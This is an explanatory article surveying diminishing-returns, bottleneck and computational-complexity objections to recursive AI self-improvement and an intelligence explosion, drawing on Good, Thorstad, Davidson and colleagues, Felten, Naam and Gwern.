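# Diminishing returns and complexity objections to recursive self-improvement

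## Recursive self-improvement and the claim of an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improving. Some writers expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement speeds up as it proceeds and carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Others expect it to run slowly or stall. Some of these critics hold that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Others argue that the difficulty of certain computational problems limits any machine, however intelligent, or that thinking achieves little until somebody runs an experiment. The debate is about sixty years old, and for most of that time neither side had much to measure. There is more to measure now that AI companies use their own systems for a growing share of their coding and research,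 though people still do part of the work.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and the British mathematician Irving John Good described a first version of the explosion in 1959, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The version that later authors quote is six years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave it one short paragraph in a long paper that is mostly about how brains store and recall meaning. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

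1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, and it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The second machine is a better designer still, so it can design a third, and so on.
5. Human intelligence ends up far behind.

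Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He also thought someone would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses any human intellectually, so its five steps don't explain how a machine of roughly human ability would become ultraintelligent. Good only guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. The philosophers David Chalmers (2010) and Nick Bostrom (2014) later gave fuller versions of the argument that start at or near the human level.

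A second difficulty is that step 4 yields a series of machines, each better than the last, but such a series need not lead to an explosion. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 150, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The scores keep rising, to 175, 187.5 and so on, but never reach 200. Or suppose that every gain is 50 points but takes twice as long to find as the previous one. The tenth gain then takes 512 times as long as the first. An explosion follows only if the gains stay large enough and come quickly enough. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but his paper has no argument that the gains would meet these conditions.

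### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of an intelligence explosion usually make three claims: AI can improve AI, the improvement speeds up, and it continues until AI is far past the human level. Most critics accept the first claim and reject the other two.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts progress as speeding up when each advance of a given size takes less time than the one before it. This is a stronger condition than a single jump in pace. A company that replaced its human researchers with AI might move five times as fast as before, then stay at that speed or slow down again. Davidson and colleagues would still call such a jump an "explosion" if the new pace were fast enough, but it would not qualify under the narrower definition above.

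The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, collects some accounts of what proponents mean by "far past the human level". Loosemore and Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. Chalmers had in mind a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. There is no agreed unit for checking such claims, which is one reason recent work tends to measure something else, such as computing power or the efficiency of algorithms.

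How quickly AI improves is a separate question from how far it eventually improves. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, better software rapidly produces progress equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in computing power. Progress then slows, and further gains have to wait for better chips and new factories. Slow, steady progress could still take AI far beyond human abilities after enough decades.

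The objection from diminishing returns challenges how fast self-improvement would proceed, and also how far it would go if returns fall steeply. Objections from computational complexity challenge both, since a problem may be so hard that more intelligence barely helps. The objection about experiments mainly concerns speed, because a trial that needs a month to run takes that long however intelligent its designer is. Thorstad's paper is the clearest example of these objections, because he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. A 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves is a less clear example. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they mainly argue that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, which is a forecast about when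 self-improvement could start. Only their idea of a "complexity brake" concerns the process itself. It holds that the more researchers understand of the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after five years.

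| Year | Linear (adds 0.2 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Hyperbolic (10 divided by the years left until year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first five years, and the hyperbolic curve is the lowest until they meet. This makes it difficult to predict later growth from early data.

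Thorstad points out that whether exponential growth counts as acceleration depends on the measure. The yearly gain increases, while the yearly percentage stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, compared with twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. For this reason most proponents have had hyperbolic growth in mind. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

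No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date when it predicts infinity. The important question is how much growth happens before it fails. Thorstad uses world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, as a warning. A hyperbola fitted to population data in a well-known 1960 paper reached infinity by 2026. It matched past data well, but birth rates then fell. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

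A proponent can reply that a self-improving machine is different because the system being improved also does the improving. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this against the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected an AI to make almost no progress while it was too weak to make useful changes to itself, then to go "FOOM", his word for very rapid self-improvement, once it passed a threshold. On this view, a long period of little progress before the threshold is not evidence against rapid progress after it. It is not evidence in favour either, and Yudkowsky described his comparisons with the history of life as good for qualitative predictions at best.

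### Marginal returns

Thorstad illustrates the main objection with an angler who fishes a deep pond and never puts a fish back. Suppose the first hour brings ten fish, the second six and the third three. The total catch rises from 10 to 16 to 19, but the marginal return, which is the number of fish each hour adds, falls. Economists say returns are diminishing when each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Returns would be constant if every hour brought ten fish, and increasing if each hour brought more than the last.

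Research may well get harder over time, since people tend to make the easy discoveries first. But discoveries in AI research also produce a better researcher, better able to make the harder discoveries that remain. Whether the rate of discovery rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and a critic who shows only that discoveries get harder has left out the other effect. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence.

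### Better software, better chips, more chips

An AI system is software running on chips, so there are three ways to improve it: better software, better chips and more chips. Davidson and colleagues treat each as a separate feedback loop. In the first, AI finds better software, which includes training algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the second, it designs better chips, taking over the research that companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC do now. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and do the work that supplies them, down to mining the raw materials.

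Software can change fastest because a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in March 2025, training a new leading model took about three months, and improving an already trained model took much less. A better chip has to go into production, and factories then have to make enough copies to matter. From the growth of NVIDIA's revenue, they estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Building a new factory takes several years.

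Software research will probably also be the first of the three that AI takes over. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have records of how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge in chip-making passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, where AI developers cannot easily collect it as training data. Chip experiments also need physical materials. Building and running factories would require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

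These differences explain why the strongest version of the explosion claim concerns software-only feedback, in which AI improves itself through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Only this route could advance AI greatly within months. It is also the most vulnerable to the objections, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run.

Davidson and colleagues compare the room for improvement on each route using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency (how much AI capability a given amount of computing power yields). They guess that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before it nears physical limits. The first five would only reduce the computation needed to train a human-level AI to what they estimate a human uses to learn; the other seven are a guess about how far the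 human brain is from the best possible learner. Chip technology might add about six orders of magnitude and chip production another five, or many more with solar power collected in space. In recent years, a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in capability like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude would produce four such jumps, a large gain but far short of the unbounded growth that the hyperbola implies.

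Bostrom considered the quickest version of an intelligence explosion in the older literature, in which AI passes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Even Davidson and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, think this version is very unlikely. In their view, the time needed to train new models and the shortage of computing power make months a more reasonable lower bound. The open question is whether the transition would take months or decades.

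### The objections in time

In June 2008, Yudkowsky considered a form of the diminishing-returns objection, that each equal step of improvement might require exponentially more self-rewriting than the last. He and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on a shared blog later that year. In 2011, Allen and Greaves replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in an *MIT Technology Review* article, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide public in 2014, and critics responded in essays over the next four years, mostly with verbal arguments and analogies. From about 2020, the debate moved to economic models. Some of the people who built them, including David Roodman and Tom Davidson, accepted that ideas get harder to find and included this in their equations.

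## The view that each improvement is harder to find than the last

In a 2011 essay, Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that AI would overtake people by 2045, which he based on the exponential progress of computing. They argued that faster computers are not enough without the right software. In AI Impacts' summary of their argument, there are three ways to get that software: learn in scientific detail how the brain works, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected the scientific work to take a very long time because of the complexity brake.

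The complexity brake arises because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system in more depth. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with computer memory, which consists of billions of identical transistors in regular rows. Evolution has refined each structure in the brain for its own job, so researchers find more variation the closer they look, and each discovery leaves more to explain. Further excerpts in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of notes on such arguments, describe scientific progress as irregular. Unpredictable insights interrupt long stretches of slow laboratory work, and sometimes a new theory forces researchers to reopen questions they thought they had settled.

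Kling thinks progress in cancer research and macroeconomics slows for the same reason. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton's work exposed complexity that nobody had known about. Both have a point, since a good theory can make old problems easy and still leave scientists with harder ones.

In *Kurzweil responds*, published about a week after the essay, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had not answered its arguments. He also argued that every circuit in the brain could not have its own design. The whole design has to fit in the genome, which by his estimate holds about 50 million bytes after compression, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain is endlessly intricate, but a weaker one to the claim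 that progress will be slow, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to discover.

Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that engineers can scan a system and simulate it without understanding it, so nobody needs a complete theory of the brain. His general point has since proved right, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that the software had to wait for brain science. Instead of scanning brains, developers of the leading AI systems train large neural networks on data. They have no detailed theory of human cognition, and they understand only part of what happens inside the networks.

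Their argument may still apply to AI research itself, which could become more specialised and slower as it advances. But they gave no rate for the slowing, so we cannot tell whether better researchers could offset it.

### Falling research productivity

Economists have measured such a rate in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, so productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. They did this for particular products, industries, firms and the American economy as a whole.

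The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace stayed roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it. Research productivity therefore fell by between 6% and 7% a year, halving about every ten years. Across the whole American economy, it halved about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues report that ideas were getting harder to find in every area they examined.

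"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a demanding measure of research productivity, because it counts every doubling in transistor numbers as the same output. By Thorstad's figures, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so doubling the later number means adding about 33 million times as many transistors. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. But percentages are the natural unit in a debate about exponential growth, and by that standard each researcher in 2014 achieved far less than earlier researchers did.

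Chip density still grew exponentially because the industry kept putting more people and money into the work. Falling productivity slows growth only if research effort does not rise fast enough to offset it. Bloom and colleagues studied human researchers, so their data cannot show whether a self-improving AI could supply the extra effort.

Thorstad cites two more cases. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries increased their agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. The drug figures are hard to interpret because, since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. Part of the fall in approvals may reflect the cost of meeting that standard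 rather than greater difficulty in finding new drugs.

The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that ideas themselves are the cause of the slowdown. The cause matters a great deal for AI, because a machine might avoid a slowdown that comes from the way people organise research. Thorstad concedes that human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and that an AI can absorb and retain large bodies of knowledge much more easily. This burden of learning is close to the specialisation that Allen and Greaves had in mind, which might therefore slow machines less than people.

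Thorstad thinks improvements get harder to find mainly because of the nature of the problems, whoever works on them. Any sensible search finds disproportionately many of the easy discoveries early, and a machine that searches sensibly will do the same. He accepts that this may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. It matters more over many rounds of self-improvement, because even a small decline in productivity per round compounds into a large one.

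### Resistance that rises with intelligence

Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what rising difficulty would do to a machine that improves itself. He began with an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the speed at which a system's intelligence rises. O is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, a team of human researchers adds a fixed amount of effort, and recalcitrance stays constant, then the system improves faster as it gets smarter, and its intelligence grows exponentially.

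Benthall changed one assumption by letting resistance rise linearly with intelligence, as it might if the system finds the easy improvements first. Effort and resistance then grow together, and the speed of improvement levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort is I + 1 and resistance is I + 10, where I is intelligence. The speed is effort divided by resistance, which is 0.18 when intelligence is 1, 0.55 when it is 10, 0.92 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000, and never reaches 1. If resistance stayed at its starting value of 11, the speed at an intelligence of 1,000 would be 91.

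In Benthall's version, intelligence still rises without limit, but in nearly a straight line. This result depends on his assumption that resistance rises in proportion to intelligence. If resistance rose only with the square root of intelligence, improvement would keep speeding up, though less than exponentially. Benthall had no data on how fast resistance rises and wrote that his model was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

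He then tried to find the resistance for one particular ability. Any system that improves itself needs to predict things, such as the effect of a change to its own code. Benthall modelled prediction as Bayesian inference, in which an agent starts with a prior (the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence) and updates it as data come in. Such an agent can get better at predicting in four ways:

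- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior. Benthall rules this out as self-improvement, because the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data, so the agent has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
- It can get better data. He sees no fixed limit here, but the agent has to go out and collect the data, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings.

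Benthall concludes that a system cannot get far by rewriting its own algorithms, and that it would mostly need faster hardware and better data. The limits he describes are real, but he does not estimate how far existing systems are from them. Exact Bayesian updating requires too much computation for most realistic problems, so practical systems have to approximate it, and better approximations might bring very large gains while still being far from perfect. The point about priors also fits real AI research poorly. A neural network's design works much like a prior, since it makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and researchers improve designs all the time by testing them on data, which an AI could also do.

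### Exponential inputs and linear chess ratings

In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten began a series of blog posts with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, in which he rejected the idea that machine intelligence could literally become infinite. He knew of almost nothing, in nature or in human affairs, that grows faster than exponentially. He therefore turned to exponential growth the next day, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

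The best historical comparison he knew was computing power, which grew by about 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. He thought even this had not changed the basic nature of human life. People value computing power for what it helps them get, such as better health, and he thought each doubling of computing power adds less to those benefits than the one before.

In computer chess, exponential improvement in the inputs brought only linear improvement in play. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both rose exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years.

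Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines is like playing chess. Let I be the intelligence of a machine. In chess, multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of rating points, which is how a logarithm behaves. By analogy, a machine's skill as a designer would be proportional to log(I), and so would the rate at which intelligence improves:

dI/dt ∝ log(I)

Over a long time T, intelligence then grows roughly like T log T. The slope of this function is log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T + log(log T). In both expressions, log T is much larger than the other term when T is large, so the two sides of the equation match more and more closely as time passes. With natural logarithms, T log T is about 23 when T is 10, 460 when T is 100 and 6,900 when T is 1,000. Linear growth would multiply intelligence by 10 at each of these steps. Felten's formula multiplies it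 by about 20 and then by 15, so the feedback adds to growth, but by a smaller factor each time.

The obvious reply is that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Leaving draws aside, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 1,200 points is a 1,000-to-1 favourite against its former self. If skill means the odds of beating a fixed opponent, then a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in skill, and chess is no longer an example of exponential inputs producing linear outputs.

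Felten's third post responded to his commenters and further discussed chess ratings and how to measure intelligence in general. He concluded that intelligence is complicated to quantify, which is also a problem for anyone who says it grows exponentially. His fourth post, on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), concerns the value of avoiding errors, where the choice of scale matters just as much. Suppose a system's error rate halves every year. By one measure, it improves exponentially forever. But going from 10% to 5% prevents 50 mistakes per thousand attempts, while going from 1% to 0.5% prevents 5.

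This answer weakens both sides, because Elo points are no more the true unit of intelligence than the odds of winning are. The chess record therefore cannot show whether returns to intelligence are logarithmic or proportional. The measure that matters for self-improvement is how much faster a better machine makes the next improvement. Chess programs do not design their successors, so they provide no evidence about that. Felten acknowledged that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess. Based on his background in computational complexity theory, he found it very plausible, and he thought the possibility cast real doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

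### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad combines these arguments. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long, including falling research productivity.

Thorstad makes another argument, which resembles Felten's about chess but draws on more fields. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts it has to explain what "intelligence" means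 here and why such an increase would give machines extraordinary powers.

The reply about Elo ratings also applies to part of this evidence, since the chess and Go results use the same scale. Thorstad anticipates the complaint that such measures track intelligence imperfectly, and he invites critics to propose others that show consistent exponential growth. He also considers whether performance might rise slowly only because successive improvements are harder to make. He says this would move the problem elsewhere without solving it. The evidence from slow performance growth would then overlap with the evidence from falling research productivity, so the two should not count as fully independent.

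Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. A bottleneck is an input that other inputs cannot replace, so a shortage of it limits output however plentiful the others are. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad applies the idea to the steps of a computation. Suppose a program runs for ten hours, and engineers cut nine of those hours to almost nothing but cannot speed up the last one. The program still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. Self-improvement has many such steps, including mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and a single slow one can delay the whole process. Some of these steps matter only for better hardware. For software, Thorstad suggests that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that performance may already be close to the best achievable, though he offers no measurement of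 how close. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, guess that software could still improve by about twelve orders of magnitude.

Growth also runs into physical limits, and Thorstad's example is again Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, and the chip overheats if too much passes through it. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, small enough that quantum effects start to interfere with how they work. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look. Such limits make unending growth impossible, but we can infer much less from them about the next few orders of magnitude, unless AI is already close to them.

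Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the prediction of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth to far beyond human ability is such a claim, so proponents must do more than show that this growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it.

Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, as Felten had done six years earlier. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met this burden, and that people should think an explosion unlikely until its proponents do. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

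The burden depends on the starting probability, for which Thorstad gives no number. Suppose it is 1%. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would raise the probability to about 50%. If the starting probability is one in a million, the same evidence would raise it only to about one in ten thousand. The burden also depends on the size of the claim. Thorstad argues against growth through many orders of magnitude of intelligence. Less evidence would be needed to support the claim that a burst of progress will take AI well past human level and then fade.

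Proponents can meet this burden of proof with new evidence. Thorstad's paper appeared in May 2024, and its case for low confidence rests partly on the lack of good data about self-improving AI. The most relevant data would be direct measurements of how much AI improves per unit of research effort, over a period long enough to show whether returns are falling. A few years of high returns would not be enough for Thorstad, who grants that early research often has constant or even increasing returns but expects them to fall later. Proponents would also need reasons to think returns will stay high until AI is far beyond human ability.

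## The view that computational complexity limits self-improving machines

Some critics think that mathematics limits how far a machine can improve. They draw on computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the difficulty of designing a better mind grows very steeply, even a very intelligent machine may make little progress.

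### How difficulty grows

A computer can find the largest of n numbers by checking each one once, so doubling n doubles the running time. Comparing every number with every other takes about n² steps, so doubling n quadruples the running time. Complexity theorists call running times such as n, n² and n³ polynomial because the exponent stays fixed as n grows. In an exponential running time such as 2ⁿ, the exponent is n, so each extra item doubles the running time.

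| Size of input (n) | Steps if the time is n² | Steps if the time is 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1,100 trillion |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1,300 billion billion billion |

For an input of 100 items, a computer running a billion steps a second finishes a calculation that takes n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps. A faster machine barely helps in the 2ⁿ case. A thousandfold speedup lets it handle only about ten more items in the same time, compared with inputs about 32 times as large in the n² case.

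P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices.

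A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, are both NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, meaning that P is different from NP, but nobody has proved it.

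These classes describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the inputs people care about are easy, as long as some inputs of each size seem to be too hard for every known method.

### Naam's argument

The novelist Ramez Naam applied these ideas to self-improving AI in two blog posts in 2014. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes both at length. In a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam said that machines could in principle become smarter than people. He argued against a fast takeoff because most interesting problems require so much computing power. For NP-hard problems, he said, exponentially more computing power produces roughly linear progress.

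His main example is computational chemistry, which uses computers to calculate how molecules behave. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet the calculations are still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the molecule, and exact modelling of quantum systems takes exponential time. A trillionfold increase in computing power lets chemists handle molecules a million times as large if the time grows as N², but adds only about 40 to N if it grows as 2ᴺ. We can therefore learn little from the analogy until we know which kind of problem designing a mind is.

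Naam calculated that if designing intelligence were an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that this makes no sense, because the AI could always produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

The 70% comes from an arithmetic error. In Naam's model, building a mind of intelligence L takes work proportional to L², and a mind works at a rate proportional to its intelligence. The team has intelligence 1 and builds an AI of intelligence 2. In the same time, that AI can do twice as much work as the team, which yields √2, or about 1.41, times as much intelligence as the team achieved. The AI can therefore build a successor of intelligence 2 × 1.41 = 2.83. Naam divided 2 by 1.41 instead of multiplying, and got 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

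The corrected model still supports him, though less dramatically. Each generation's intelligence is twice the square root of the previous one's, so the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4 without reaching it. Naam's second post used a reader's spreadsheet of such sequences and concluded that almost any difficulty steeper than linear prevents a runaway. How low the ceiling is depends heavily on how steep the difficulty is:

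| Work needed to build intelligence L | First five generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| L to the power 1.1 | 1, 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| L to the power 1.5 | 1, 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.31 | 8 |
| L² | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| L³ | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

With a power of 1.1, growth stops only at about two thousand times the ability of the original team. Even the ceiling of 4 would be a large change, since an intelligence of 1 is that of the whole team that built the first AI. Gwern makes a similar point about Naam's demand for "escape velocity". Good never said that intelligence had to increase forever, and the important question is how far above human ability it stops increasing.

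The ceiling also depends on the assumptions that every generation has the same time and computing power and that each starts from scratch. Suppose instead that each generation has twice the computing power of the one before, and that work is proportional to intelligence multiplied by computing power. The AI of intelligence 2 then does four times as much work as the team and builds an AI of intelligence 4. That one does sixteen times as much work as the team and builds an AI of intelligence 8. Intelligence doubles in every generation, although difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence. The ceiling also disappears if research accumulates from one generation to the next.

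Naam's argument is also weak because he had no evidence for any particular row of the table. Complexity theory measures difficulty against the size of an input, such as the number of cities on a route. "Build a mind of intelligence 3" is not a problem of that kind, and nobody has shown that the work required grows as the square, cube or exponential of any quantity.

### Myhrvold's version

In a passage quoted by Gwern, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems are provably so complicated that computers will always find them hard or impossible. He concludes that, at least for now, people who can push forward the boundary of such problems need never fear running out of work. He gives chess and Go as examples of what machines had already mastered.

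Gwern replies that chess and Go are also hard in this sense. Even deciding which player can win from a given Go position may be harder than anything in NP, yet programs play far better than any person. Programs have since had similar success in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems for roughly three hours each. Myhrvold may be right that mathematics will never run out of hard problems, but this gives people no advantage over machines in solving them.

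### Five premises

Gwern reconstructs the general argument that complexity will keep AI weak. Its main premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
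5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five were true, even the most intelligent AI would change little. Gwern thinks each is doubtful or false.

The claim that real tasks are hard usually relies on proofs about finding the exact best answer for every possible input, which people rarely need. Programs have found the provably shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. One planning program turned a scheduling task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Naam gave protein folding as one example of exponential difficulty, but Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of most proteins well without solving the general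 problem exactly.

Agents can also change the task. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* applied the argument specifically to self-improvement. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory involve versions of the travelling salesman problem and of graph colouring, which is also NP-hard. The commenter argued that if P differs from NP in a strong enough sense, work on new hardware and software could soon reach diminishing returns. But engineers already lay out chips with approximate methods, and a self-improving AI would only need better approximations. How much it could gain depends on how far present designs are from the best possible ones. On the world tour, even a perfect solution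 would save at most 0.05% of the distance, however easy or hard the problem is to solve.

Approximation has proven limits too. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than known methods do. One example is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. This weakens Gwern's case only for the worst inputs, since a program can still do much better than 87.8% on ordinary ones.

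The premise that the best agent can be only slightly ahead leaves out constant factors, the influences on speed that do not depend on the size of the input. Better code and specialised chips can make the same method run hundreds or thousands of times faster. Gwern suggests that this could double the size of the problems an agent can solve, or multiply it by ten, which is right for polynomial problems. But if a task requires 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten items to the largest input the agent can handle, as Naam would expect. For such tasks, Gwern has to rely on approximation and typical cases.

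Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, argues that such limits do not give people an advantage over machines. If P differs from NP, the restriction applies to all ordinary digital computation, and plausibly to human brains as well. Robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb better than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

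Naam's second post assumes a fixed amount of computation, but a capable AI, or the company that owns it, can acquire more hardware. AI systems can also be copied. The science fiction writer William Hertling agreed with Naam that AI would not far surpass human level within weeks, but he expected many copies to have a similar effect more slowly. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Chips have improved more slowly than that in recent years, which would lengthen Hertling's timetable.

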